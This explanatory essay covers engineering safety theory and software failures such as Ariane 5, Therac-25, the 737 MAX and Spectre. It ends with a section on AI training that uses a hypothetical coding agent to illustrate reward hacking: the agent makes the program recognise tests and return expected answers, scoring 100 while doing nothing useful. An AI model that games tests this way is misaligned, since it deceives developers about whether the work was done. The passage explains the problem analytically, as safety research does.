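Partitioning would not have saved the lander, because the false signal reached the software through the proper channel. Monitoring might have saved it, since a lander cannot touch down at an altitude of 1,500 metres. Neither helps much when one part affects another physically, outside the computers. Rushby mentions the tyres and fuel tanks of Concorde as an example. In 2000 a Concorde crashed near Paris after pieces of a burst tyre hit the wing and a tank ruptured.

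He attributes all such misbehaviour to not knowing the requirements, the components' full behaviour or how the components interact. He also suspects that talk of emergence is "more glitter than substance", because a property seems emergent only until somebody explains it.

### Leveson's theory of safety as control

Leveson gives emergence a much larger role. In the handbook, she writes that engineers have traditionally handled complexity by taking a system apart, studying each piece and combining the results. This method works for weight, because an aircraft weighs as much as all its parts together, and for reliability if the parts fail independently. For example, a system that needs all 20 of its parts, each with a reliability of 0.99, has a reliability of 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The method doesn't work for a property that depends on how the parts affect one another.

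A flight simulator at the University of Graz in Austria had the same rudder pedals as the real aircraft, but they kept breaking only in the simulator. The cause was in the software, which did not reproduce the slight dip of a real aircraft's nose as it comes to a stop. Without that cue, pilots pressed the brakes harder and longer than necessary. An engineer who looked only at the pedals might have ordered stronger ones instead of correcting the software.

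Leveson treats safety as an emergent property that a system keeps only while something enforces *constraints* on its behaviour, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. She calls whatever enforces a constraint a *controller*. It may be a person, a program or an organisation, and it acts on the system and receives feedback about the result. If airlines could choose their routes and times freely, too many aircraft might arrive at Heathrow at five o'clock. Air traffic controllers prevent this by giving pilots instructions and watching where the aircraft go.

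Each controller also needs a *process model*, a representation of the system's current state. An accident can happen when this model is wrong, even if every part works. The lander's touchdown variable was part of such a model, and it showed the craft on the ground while the craft was still high in the air.

The controls extend to managers, regulators and insurers. The lander's team had to reach Mars for about half the cost of the earlier Mars Pathfinder mission. Many of its staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and some key technical areas had only one engineer each. The review board believed these conditions led to a breakdown in communication between groups. In Leveson's theory, this breakdown is as much a part of the explanation as the missing line of code, because nobody was making sure that the leg engineers' results reached the programmers.

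Her theory depends only on the claim, which Rushby also accepts, that studying the parts separately is not enough to predict safety. It does not depend on the stronger claim that nobody could predict safety from the parts. An engineer who knew exactly how the lander's legs, sensors and software behaved could have predicted the crash on paper.

### The four steps of STPA

Leveson turned the theory into a hazard analysis method called *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA). It has four steps, shown here using the lander.

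1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is the failure of the mission. A hazard has to be a state of the whole system, with no mention of particular parts, such as "the lander reaches the surface faster than it can withstand". Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that the lander must not do so.
2. Draw the control structure. The leg sensors and radar send feedback to the software, which commands the engines. Nobody on Earth can intervene during the descent.
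3. Find the unsafe control actions. Analysts take each command and consider four ways in which it could lead to a hazard.
4. Explain how each unsafe action could come about. Possible reasons include wrong feedback, missing requirements and design errors as well as broken parts. Analysts also consider how a correct command might go unexecuted.

The handbook requires stating the circumstances of a command, because the command that shuts down the engines is essential at one moment and disastrous at another. The third step gives the following results for that command.

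| How the command is unsafe | On the lander |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The engines keep firing after touchdown, and the lander may tip over |
| The controller gives it when it does harm | The engines stop while the lander is 40 metres up |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The engines stop more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply, because the shutdown is a single command |

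In the fourth step, the analysts would ask why the software might stop the engines 40 metres up. One answer is that its process model wrongly shows a touchdown. They would then ask what could make a sensor signal a touchdown while the lander was still in the air, which an engineer who worked on the legs could have told them. They would then require the software to discard earlier signals, and add a test that sends a brief false one during the descent.

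All this is easy with hindsight. The 50 experts at JPL had already identified the premature signal without using STPA, so the method would have helped only if it had led somebody to run that test. Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories of unsafe action as provably complete, but that completeness covers only the ways a command can be unsafe. Analysts may still miss some of the reasons in the fourth step.

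The handbook also reports that, in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. However, these results were reported by the method's own developers. A fairer test would give independent teams a mixture of designs, some of which later had accidents, without telling them which. Judges would count false alarms as well as discoveries, because a method that flags everything will never miss a cause.

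### Whether complex systems must have accidents

Perrow was much less hopeful than Leveson about what analysis could achieve. He developed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, summarise the theory in order to criticise it. With one unstated premise added (the third), it runs roughly as follows:

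1. Some systems are *interactively complex*. Their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand.
2. Some of these systems are also *tightly coupled*, so that a change in one part rapidly affects many others.
3. In any large system, small things go wrong from time to time.
4. In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, some of these small failures will combine unexpectedly and spread before the operators can respond.
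5. Attempts to make such a system safer add to its complexity, and so make accidents more likely.
6. Such systems will therefore have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent, and people should not build them where an accident would be catastrophic.

Arithmetic supports the fourth premise. A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts that might interact. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The parts in most of these combinations will never affect one another, but no design team can examine every combination to make sure. Adding ten safety devices raises the number of pairs to 5,995.

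The fifth premise matters most. Without it, engineers could keep reducing the probability of an accident until it was negligible, as with Virilio's shipwrecks. Perrow gives examples of safety measures that caused accidents. The designers of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan installed zirconium inside it as an extra safety feature. In 1966 a piece of the zirconium broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Leveson gives a similar example from a NASA experimental aircraft, which had two versions of its control system in case one contained an error. Every software problem found during flight testing came from the program that managed the two versions, not from the control software itself.

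Dulac and colleagues accept that redundancy can backfire in this way, but reply that it is the only engineering remedy Perrow considers. Designers can also replace a dangerous material, remove needless complexity, or shape connectors so that they fit only the right way round. They can loosen the coupling, as air traffic control does by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. Nor do they have to foresee every cause of an accident, since lifeboats are useful whatever sinks the ship. (The Eastland shows that lifeboats can also help to sink it.)

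The Fermi reactor accident supports both this reply and Perrow's argument, because an added safety device caused it and a simpler reactor would have avoided it. The lander would also have been safer if its software had done less. JPL's board concluded that, in hindsight, the software should not have read the leg sensors before the last 40 metres, though waiting until then would have made the load on the processor jump near the end of the descent.

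The reply therefore refutes the fifth premise as a general rule, and with it the claim that accidents are inevitable however people design such systems. But a weaker version of Perrow's conclusion still holds. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that people choose complex, tightly coupled designs because these often do more, and more efficiently. Simpler designs can "usually" achieve the same basic goals, so in some cases they cannot. If, in one of those cases, the system's function cannot be separated from its danger and an accident would be intolerable, Perrow's advice not to build the system still makes sense.

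His theory is hard to test against accident records, because a system that has run safely for 40 years may still have an accident next year. Some researchers offered air traffic control and American aircraft carriers as counterexamples, calling them *high reliability organizations*. Dulac and colleagues answer that these systems are loosely coupled, at least in peacetime, when a carrier can delay or divert its aircraft. That seems right for air traffic control, but if people judge how tightly coupled a system is only after seeing its safety record, no record can count against the theory. In a proper test, independent judges would rate systems for complexity and coupling before anyone compared their accident rates.

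### Hollnagel, Leveson and learning from success

The theories so far all try to explain accidents, and the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel believes that people should also study what happens when there is no accident. Working conditions seldom match the instructions exactly, so people continually adjust what they do. Hollnagel calls this *performance variability*. These adjustments are why work usually succeeds, but now and then they combine to produce an accident. Leveson quotes him as saying that "things basically happen in the same way, regardless of the outcome".

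Hollnagel uses *Safety-I* for what he considers the usual approach, which tries to reduce the number of things that go wrong. In his alternative, *Safety-II*, organisations try to increase the number of things that go right. An investigator would first establish how the work normally succeeds and then look for the variations that led to trouble. Hollnagel warns that organisations cannot prevent failures by suppressing variability, because that would suppress successes too.

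In *Safety-III*, Leveson rejects nearly all of this. She denies that Safety-I was ever the usual approach, since safety engineers have always tried to prevent accidents before they happen. Hospitals, for example, sterilise their instruments without waiting for an infection. She also finds "go right" too vague to guide anyone. Her example of a chemical plant that runs reliably but pollutes shows that more success does not have to mean less harm.

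Her most practical objection is that people learn the wrong lessons from success. Someone who skips a step in a procedure without harm concludes that skipping it is safe. People often discover the limits of safe behaviour only by crossing them, and they may cross them a hundred times before anything goes wrong.

Leveson agrees with Hollnagel that people's adaptability is valuable, but she argues that it depends on the design of the system around them. To adapt, people need to know that something is wrong, get accurate information in time, and have some means of acting on it. The operators at Fukushima were well trained, but they lost their instruments and controls when the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement.

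She also thinks limiting variability is sometimes right even when it has a drawback. Airlines lock their cockpit doors to keep attackers out. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used the lock to keep the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, but intruders remain the more likely danger.

Her complaint about vagueness is a convincing objection to Hollnagel's slogans, but a less convincing one to his claim about causes, which one of her own cases supports. A nurse did not give a patient a medicine before an operation, and the patient was harmed. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, and no harm had followed. But this type of operation was new to the hospital and required the medicine, and nobody had told her. She had followed the same practice in the cases that went well and the one that went badly. The problem had occurred three times before investigators analysed it with Leveson's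 methods. An observer of routine work might have noticed earlier that nobody was clearly responsible for the medicine.

The lander supports both Hollnagel's view and Leveson's. If every false signal had lasted less than 10 milliseconds, the same software would not have cut the engines early, and a safe landing would have counted as proof that the software worked. Success and failure would have come from the same process, as Hollnagel says. But the remedy was the kind of constraint Leveson recommends, one that stopped the software from acting on an old signal.

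Researchers could settle part of the dispute by comparing bad days with ordinary ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that nurses skip a certain check on 42% of the shifts in which a patient comes to harm, and on 40% of the shifts in which nobody does. An investigator who looked only at the harmful shifts would blame the skipped check, although nurses skip it almost as often on ordinary shifts. These figures would favour Hollnagel. If they were 50% and 5%, the work would differ greatly between good days and bad, and Leveson would have reason to concentrate on what went wrong. Researchers would also need to compare combinations of adjustments, because Hollnagel expects trouble from unusual combinations of ordinary behaviour.

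The other factual question is which approach prevents more harm. Leveson cites the sharp fall in aviation accidents as evidence for safety engineering. But she also credits the extensive data that the industry collects from everyday operations, so its record does not clearly show which approach works better. A trial could compare them by randomly assigning some hospitals to study and strengthen their normal work and others to redesign it after a hazard analysis.

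The researchers would have to use medical records to count injured patients, because incident reports can mislead. Leveson cites a 1970s study of schemes that rewarded groups of workers for having few accidents. Reported incidents fell, but serious accidents increased, because workers had hidden the minor incidents and nobody had dealt with their causes.

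## Software: behaviour that nobody specified

Every copy of Mars Polar Lander's software was missing the same line of code. Nothing damaged the program on the way to Mars, and a backup computer running it would have cut the engines at the same moment. Some engineers conclude from cases like this that software never fails.

### The argument that software never fails

Entropic Thoughts' *Software Never Fails*, a blog post about building robust systems, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

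1. A failure is an event in which a component stops doing what its designers built it to do, as when a fan blade snaps.
2. A program is pure design, a list of instructions that does not wear out or change by itself. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in a memory chip, the chip has failed, not the program.
3. No such event can therefore happen to a program. If a program does harm, it was disposed to do so from the moment somebody installed it.

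Heartbleed, a security flaw that came to light in 2014, is a good example. OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, responded to certain malformed requests by sending pieces of the server's memory, which could include passwords. Nobody wanted this, but no server had broken down, and each affected server would have responded the same way in its first minute of service.

A program can seem to wear out because of its design. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a version of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, that failed to release about 3 MB of memory each time it packaged a project. After 2,000 rounds it occupied 6.7 GB. A fresh copy would have grown at the same rate, so age was not the cause.

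The argument depends on the meaning of "built it to do". If the phrase means whatever the instructions say, the conclusion is true but nearly trivial, because a working computer always follows its instructions. If it means what the specification requires, a program can fail on its first run. Leveson's book ties failure to the specification, so a sorting program that puts names in the wrong order has failed at its function even though it never worked. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), on the loss of a European rocket, uses both senses. It states that software "does not fail in the same sense as a mechanical system" and soon afterwards calls for backups against "software failures".

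This is partly a dispute about a word, but it affects the choice of remedy. Suppose each of two computers has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking down during a flight. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. If both computers run a program with an error that this flight will trigger, both will be lost. A second computer running the same program therefore protects well against broken hardware but not against a mistake in the program. For this reason, it makes sense to keep "component failure" for a breakdown and to call the program's departure from its specification a design error.

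### Three ways correct software can be unsafe

Removing every departure from the specification would still not make software safe. Leveson, in *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, lists three ways in which software can be reliable and "correct" and still be unsafe. Her example of a hazard, a chemical reactor that contains catalyst while no cooling water is flowing, can illustrate all three:

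- **Unsafe requirement.** The specification tells the software to open the catalyst valve before the water valve, and the software does so.
- **Missing requirement.** The specification covers each valve but says nothing about their order, and the software sometimes opens the catalyst valve first.
- **Unspecified behaviour.** The specification gives the right order and the software follows it, but the software also does something else, such as closing the water valve whenever somebody prints a report.

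Tests drawn from the specification will pass the software with the unsafe requirement, because the software meets that requirement. They will probably not cover the missing requirement. They will reveal the unspecified behaviour only if somebody happens to print a report during the test.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The fault in the Boeing 737 MAX's control software was mainly an unsafe requirement. The aircraft's large engines sit further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changes how it handles when the nose is high. Boeing added a program called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

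On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 gave readings about 21 degrees too high. More than twenty times, MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots corrected it, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. According to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, the aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Five months later, a similar malfunction brought down another MAX in Ethiopia and killed 157 people, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported.

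A sensor gave false readings in the Lion Air crash, but MCAS responded to them as its requirements specified. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* summarises the Indonesian investigators' findings. Boeing had followed official American guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. Boeing had also not examined what would happen if MCAS repeatedly activated in error. The investigators concluded that these assumptions did not fit the hazard rating of "major" that Boeing had given the malfunction, which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

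Boeing later changed the software so that MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than the pilot can overcome with the control column. Each change adds a rule that the original specification lacked, so the case also fits the description of a missing requirement. This overlap is hard to avoid, because any requirement that is too broad lacks an exception. Still, anyone who read the original requirements could have seen that a single sensor controlled the tail. Engineers can find an unsafe requirement like this one by reviewing the specification, without having to imagine a situation it leaves out, as they must to find a missing requirement.

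### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds into its launch sequence on 4 June 1996. It carried two identical units for measuring its position and movement, one active and one in reserve, which ran almost the same software as those on the older Ariane 4. Part of that software aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after liftoff. It still kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, because on Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart if somebody halted the countdown in its last seconds, instead of a full realignment that took at least 45 minutes. The Ariane programme had used the quick restart once, in 1989, and Ariane 5 did not need it.

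The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recovered both units from the swamp and savanna near the launch site and reconstructed what happened:

1. The alignment program calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed, which built up five times as fast as on Ariane 4.
2. It tried to convert this number to a 16-bit integer, a format that holds only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The number was too large, and the computer raised an *exception*, a signal that it could not complete the operation.
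3. The specification required the unit to report any exception, save a record of it and shut down its processor. The reserve unit did this first, and the active unit about 0.05 seconds later.
4. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart, and its self-destruct system fired as designed.

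The engineers had found seven variables at risk of overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor. They reasoned that those variables were either physically limited or well within range, which was true on Ariane 4.

The requirement to shut down was unsafe. It made sense for a random hardware fault, which would probably affect only one unit, but a design error affected both at once. The rule switched off what the board called "two still healthy critical units of equipment". The board thought the units should have kept sending their best estimates.

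The Ariane 5 failure also involved a missing requirement. The project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the specification for the measuring units, so nobody tested the units against it. The board concluded that the supplier could have exposed the error by feeding simulated flight data into a unit on the ground. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) goes further, arguing that the real causes were mistakes in working out what the whole rocket and its surroundings required, not mistakes in the software.

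The software would probably have kept flying safely on Ariane 4 for years. The program would have responded to a large number in the same way on either rocket, but only Ariane 5 gave it one.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with radiation. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, report that hospitals installed eleven of the machines and that six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The machine could treat shallow tumours with electrons or deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a very strong electron beam at a metal target. For electron treatment, it used a much weaker beam, and a turntable moved the target out of the way.

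In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, then went back and corrected it. She had done the job for some time and typed quickly. Leveson and Turner explain what the software did:

1. When she entered "x", the software chose settings for an X-ray beam and began adjusting the machine's magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
2. She changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the 8 seconds were up.
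3. One part of the program moved the turntable to the position for electrons. Another part, which controlled the beam, looked for changes only while it was adjusting the first magnet, so it kept the X-ray settings.
4. The screen showed "beam ready", and nothing in the software compared the beam with the turntable.

The doctors had prescribed 180 rads, and simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000, roughly 90 to 140 times as much. The machine displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated an underdose, so the operator pressed the key to continue. The patient died five months later. After a second patient suffered an overdose in the same room in April, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the error at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that it required fast typing.

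The Therac-25 is the clearest case of unspecified behaviour, because nobody had asked for a way to fire the strong beam without the target in place. It also fits the description of a missing requirement, since AECL had written hardly any specification for the software. But if one counts the unwritten rule that the beam must match the screen, the program was wrong. Leveson and Turner call the Therac-25 unusual because it involved coding errors, whereas they write that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements.

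The older Therac-20 contained the same error, but separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the error only blew fuses whenever a new class of students began making odd corrections at the keyboard. On the Therac-25, AECL had left much of this protection to the software. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

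AECL had analysed the machine's safety in 1983 with a fault tree that left out programming errors. The analysis assumed that software "does not degrade due to wear, fatigue, or reproduction process". This is true, and it is the second premise of the argument that software never fails. AECL left the program out of the analysis for this reason, but it should have examined the program more closely, because any error would be in every machine from the start.

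Later AECL went to the other extreme and, according to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, gave software events a "generic failure rate" of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one in 10,000 hours. A failure rate can make sense for software, because users introduce randomness even when the program has none. An overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 came from a different error, involving a counter that could hold only the numbers 0 to 255. The program added one to the counter on each pass through a set-up routine, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped a check on the turntable. An operator who pressed the "set" button at a random moment had a 1 in 256 chance of hitting that pass, and about an even chance of hitting it at least once in 177 presses. The rate therefore depends on both the program and its users, and one figure cannot cover every error. The error in Tyler appeared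 only when somebody typed quickly, so its rate would have risen as operators gained experience.

### Undefined behaviour in C

The Therac-25's programmer wrote the dangerous instructions without realising it, but in the language C, the dangerous behaviour may not be in the programmer's text at all. A *compiler* is a program that translates that text into instructions for a processor. The C standard, the compiler's specification, places no requirements on certain operations, such as dividing by zero or reading beyond the end of an array. Programmers call the result *undefined behaviour*.

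The following function is meant to return the size of a buffer. Its argument `b` is a pointer, a number that gives a location in memory. A *null* pointer points to nothing.

```c
int get_size(struct buffer *b) {
    int n = b->size;     /* uses the pointer */
    if (b == NULL)       /* checks it, too late */
        return -1;
    return n;
}
```

The programmer has made a small mistake, since the check should come before the use. A compiler can turn it into a larger one by reasoning as follows:

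1. The first line uses `b`. If `b` were null, the behaviour would be undefined, and the standard would allow anything.
2. The compiler therefore only has to produce correct results for cases in which `b` is not null.
3. In those cases the check is always false, so the compiler can delete it.

An error of this kind in Linux became a security hole in 2009. Using a null pointer normally stops the program, so checking the pointer only after its first use seemed harmless. But an attacker could sometimes make that use succeed. The check was then the last defence, and the compiler had removed it.

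Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues built a tool to find code that a compiler may discard for such reasons (*Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, 2013). They ran it on all 8,575 packages containing C or the related language C++ in a version of Debian, a widely used edition of Linux. It found at least one instance in 3,471 of them, or 40%. In a separate search of well-known systems, the tool found 160 new bugs that developers confirmed and fixed.

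Some of the tool's reports are false alarms, because programmers also write checks that serve no purpose. Wang and colleagues examined every report for two large programs and judged 4 of 79 to be false alarms. Another 26 were "time bombs", code that no compiler they tested would discard yet. The tool also missed 3 of 10 known examples. The 40% figure is 13 years old, and compilers and testing tools have changed since, so it is better evidence of how easily programmers make the mistake than of how many such errors exist today.

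Compiler writers use this freedom because it makes programs faster. Let P be the program as written, P′ the compiler's version, and U(x) the statement that P has undefined behaviour on input x. The compiler may replace P with P′ if, for every input x,

U(x) or P(x) = P′(x).

When the standard leaves more inputs undefined, the compiler can choose from more versions P′, some of which are faster. Suppose a loop uses a pointer a million times, each time through a helper function that first checks whether it is null. If the code has already used the pointer, the compiler can drop a million checks. Leaving inputs undefined also helps where processors give different results, as they do when a program shifts the bits of a 32-bit number by 32 places. To make the results agree, a compiler would have to add a test to many shifts, and the standard avoids this by leaving the case undefined. In *Undefined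 Behavior*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2012) say the rule exists to give compilers this freedom to suit each processor.

The speed and the danger have the same source, but they can be partly separated. Programmers can tell the popular compiler GCC to keep null-pointer checks, as Linux now does, with a small loss of speed. Wang and colleagues point out that GCC's options do not cover every kind of undefined behaviour, and that other compilers may interpret the same options differently.

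"Undefined" here means undefined by the language standard. The specification of Linux, written or implied, forbids handing control to an attacker. A compiler can therefore follow the language standard and still produce a program that violates the program's own specification.

### Spectre: a leak through time

A processor's manual specifies what each instruction does to stored data, but usually not how long the instruction takes. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that extract secret data by measuring how long instructions take.

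Fetching data from main memory can take as long as hundreds of simple calculations. While it waits, a fast processor guesses which way the program will go and works ahead, which engineers call *speculative execution*. This saves time if the guess is right. Otherwise the processor discards the results, and according to its manual, the program runs as if the extra work had never been done.

But some traces of the work remain, because the processor keeps recently fetched data in a small, fast memory called a cache and does not clear it after a wrong guess. Suppose an archivist fetches a file from the basement while a colleague checks whether the reader may see it. The reader is refused, so the archivist leaves the file on a trolley by the desk. Another visitor who asks for the same file and gets it within seconds can infer that somebody has just requested it. Similarly, a program can time its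 own requests for data to infer which data the discarded work accessed, and if that depended on a password, the program learns something about the password.

No part fails in such an attack, and the program whose secret leaks may contain no error. The leak was unwanted, and it was undefined because the manuals left differences in timing unspecified. It was also largely unexpected. Researchers had known for years that caches can leak information, but processors had used speculative execution for two decades before anybody published this attack.

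Simple processors that do not work ahead, such as those in the Raspberry Pi computers of the time, were immune. The leak was therefore not an inherent part of computing, though it was hard to avoid in computers as fast as people had come to expect. Manufacturers and programmers have since blocked many of the leaks, but the fixes slow computers by an amount that ranges from negligible to severe depending on the task.

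### Memory-safe languages

Programmers have had much more success in getting speed without memory errors, such as using a piece of memory after freeing it or writing past the end of an array. Around 2020, Microsoft and Google's Chrome team each reported that about 70% of their serious security flaws were memory errors. *Memory-safe* languages prevent these errors. Many, such as Java, do so partly by searching for unused memory while the program runs, which slows it down. Rust's compiler does most of the checking before the program runs.

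In Rust, each piece of memory has one owner, a variable in the program. When the owner goes out of use, the program releases the memory automatically. The compiler rejects any program in which another part might use the memory after its release. Ordinary references cannot be null, and if a value may be absent, the programmer has to deal with that case before using the value. The faulty C function above therefore has no direct equivalent in safe Rust. Array positions are often unknown until the program runs, so Rust checks them then.

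The best-known large-scale evidence comes from Android, Google's operating system for phones. Google reported that memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022 as programmers wrote more of the new code in memory-safe languages, without having to rewrite the old code. By 2025 these made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities, down from 76% in 2019.

Bun was about 535,000 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and its developers kept finding the same kinds of memory error. In May 2026, Sumner used AI agents to translate all of it into Rust in 11 days. The new version fixed 128 bugs and ran 2% to 5% faster in tests of web servers and common programming tasks. In the test where the old version had used 6.7 GB of memory, the new one levelled off at about 0.6 GB.

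The comparison does not isolate the effect of the language, because the developers also improved their tools for finding memory leaks, and Sumner credits the speed to a way of optimising Rust and C++ code together. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the AI model. But the result is good evidence that safety need not slow a program down much, especially since the new version keeps array checks that the old one left out on macOS and Linux.

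Two limits remain. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for some checks the compiler would normally make. Most of these blocks call C and C++ libraries. The translation also introduced 19 known errors, which have since been fixed. In one, which no memory rule forbids, a line that updated a list was inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished programs, so the update was left out too.

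Another of the 19 shows how a safe language handles an error it cannot prevent. A mistake in the old code could make it write one place past the end of a list. In Rust, the program stopped instead. For a programming tool, stopping is far better than silently corrupting memory, but for a rocket it may not be. Ariane 5's software was written in Ada, which has similar checks, and the computer detected that the number was too large. In C, the same conversion would have been undefined behaviour, with an unpredictable result. Ada gave a definite error signal, but the specification required the computer to respond by shutting down, which was disastrous in flight.

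### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification can rule out more errors than a safe language. A proof about software has the form

M, A ⊢ φ,

where M is a mathematical model of the program, A is a list of assumptions about everything else, and φ is the property to prove. It establishes that whenever the assumptions hold and the model is accurate, the program has the property on every possible input. No amount of testing can do this for a program with a vast number of inputs.

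The proof does not show whether the program has any property that does not follow from φ. Suppose φ, for a program that sorts a list of names, is "the output is in alphabetical order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies φ, since an empty list is never out of order. The engineer can rule this program out by also requiring the output to contain the same names as the input. But a program that satisfies both conditions may still take a century to finish, or send the names to a stranger. Rushby's unstated requirements are likewise properties that do not follow from φ.

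A proof that a program does only what its specification allows therefore rules out unspecified behaviour, at least at the level of detail the specification uses, but it doesn't protect against an unsafe requirement. Engineers could have given a sound proof that Ariane 5's measuring units shut down after every exception, as their specification required.

A proof's assumptions and model can also leave gaps. In 2009, the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, proved that its C code meets its specification. The proof assumes that the hardware behaves as specified and does not cover leaks through timing, so it does not protect against Spectre. CompCert, a C compiler proved correct, preserves the meaning of the programs it translates but guarantees nothing for a program whose behaviour is undefined.

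Writing a proof can still reveal a missing requirement, because engineers must state their assumptions. To prove that Ariane 5's conversion would never overflow, somebody would have had to write down an upper limit for the rocket's horizontal speed. An engineer who knew the new trajectory could then have seen that the limit was wrong.

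## AI systems: behaviour that comes with training

An engineer can state a limit for one variable in a rocket's software, but nobody can do the same for most of what a large language model does, because nobody writes its program. A language model is a *neural network*, a long calculation that depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its developers choose examples and a *training signal*, which scores the network's output. An algorithm then gradually adjusts the parameters to improve the score. The result is a list of numbers, with no line that an engineer could read as an instruction such as "open the water valve first".

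The training examples and signal do not fully determine how a trained system will behave. Suppose a toy network decides on loans from ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible applicants. If the examples give the right answer for 1,000 of them, the other 24 could each be approved or refused, so 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, different rules agree with every example. A language model has vastly more possible inputs, and its examples cover a tiny fraction of them.

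Training tends to favour some of these rules over others, which is why networks are useful on new inputs at all, but developers have only partial control over which rule they get. At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The models ended up with different values because the researchers had earlier trained them on different documents about their intended behaviour. The fine-tuning examples were compatible with both sets of values.

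Most of a trained network's behaviour is therefore undefined by its training data. The specification can still cover that behaviour, because it usually includes general rules such as not harming the user. The same distinction applied to undefined behaviour in C.

### A model of policies and scores

A simple model of how a training signal can go wrong comes from Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of the ways AI might contribute to a catastrophe. Let Π be the set of feasible *policies*, where a policy is a rule for what the system does in each situation. Gₛ(π) is the score of policy π on the measure the developers specified, Gₕ(π) is its value by the standard they really care about, and Πₕ is the set of policies they would accept. The measure has a defect if

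argmax Gₛ ⊄ Πₕ,

that is, if at least one of the policies with the highest score is unacceptable.

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a file editor. In a hypothetical example, developers ask a coding agent to repair a faulty program and score the agent by the percentage of tests the program then passes.

| Policy | Gₛ (tests passed) | Gₕ (real value) | Acceptable? |
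|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the fault | 95 | 95 | Yes |
| Repair part of it and report the rest | 80 | 85 | Yes |
| Change nothing | 10 | 10 | No |
| Make the program recognise the tests and return the expected answers | 100 | 0 | No |

In *reward hacking*, an AI system scores well on a training signal or test without doing the task its designers intended, so the policy with the highest score can be worthless.

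A measure can differ from the real value without causing any trouble. If Gₛ were always half of Gₕ plus ten points, it would rank every policy in the same order. Sienicki and Sienicki also prove that a small enough error is tolerable. If Gₛ and Gₕ never differ by more than ε, let π* be the policy with the highest real value and π′ the one with the highest score. Then

Gₕ(π*) ≤ Gₛ(π*) + ε ≤ Gₛ(π′) + ε ≤ Gₕ(π′) + 2ε,

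so choosing by score costs at most 2ε.

The guarantee holds only if ε covers every feasible policy. Developers who looked at only the first three rows of the table would find a largest difference of 5 and conclude that they could lose at most 10 points. In the fourth row the difference is 100, and choosing by score loses 95 points. A weak agent might never find the policy in that row, so the measure could look sound until a more capable agent found it.

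The model identifies the policy that scores highest, but a trained network may not follow it. The model still shows that a defect in the measure is different from bundling. Repairing the fault and cheating are not bundled in the table, because the policy in the first row repairs the fault without cheating. If the developers scored the agent on tests it had never seen, the cheating policy might pass only 10% of them, and honest repair would score highest.

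Whether an unwanted behaviour is bundled with a wanted skill depends on which designs are available, and for neural networks that is hard to determine. Some setting of the parameters may well give a network the skill without the behaviour, but developers can only build networks that some training method can produce, and they have to find out by experiment which ones those are.

### The five problems of 2016

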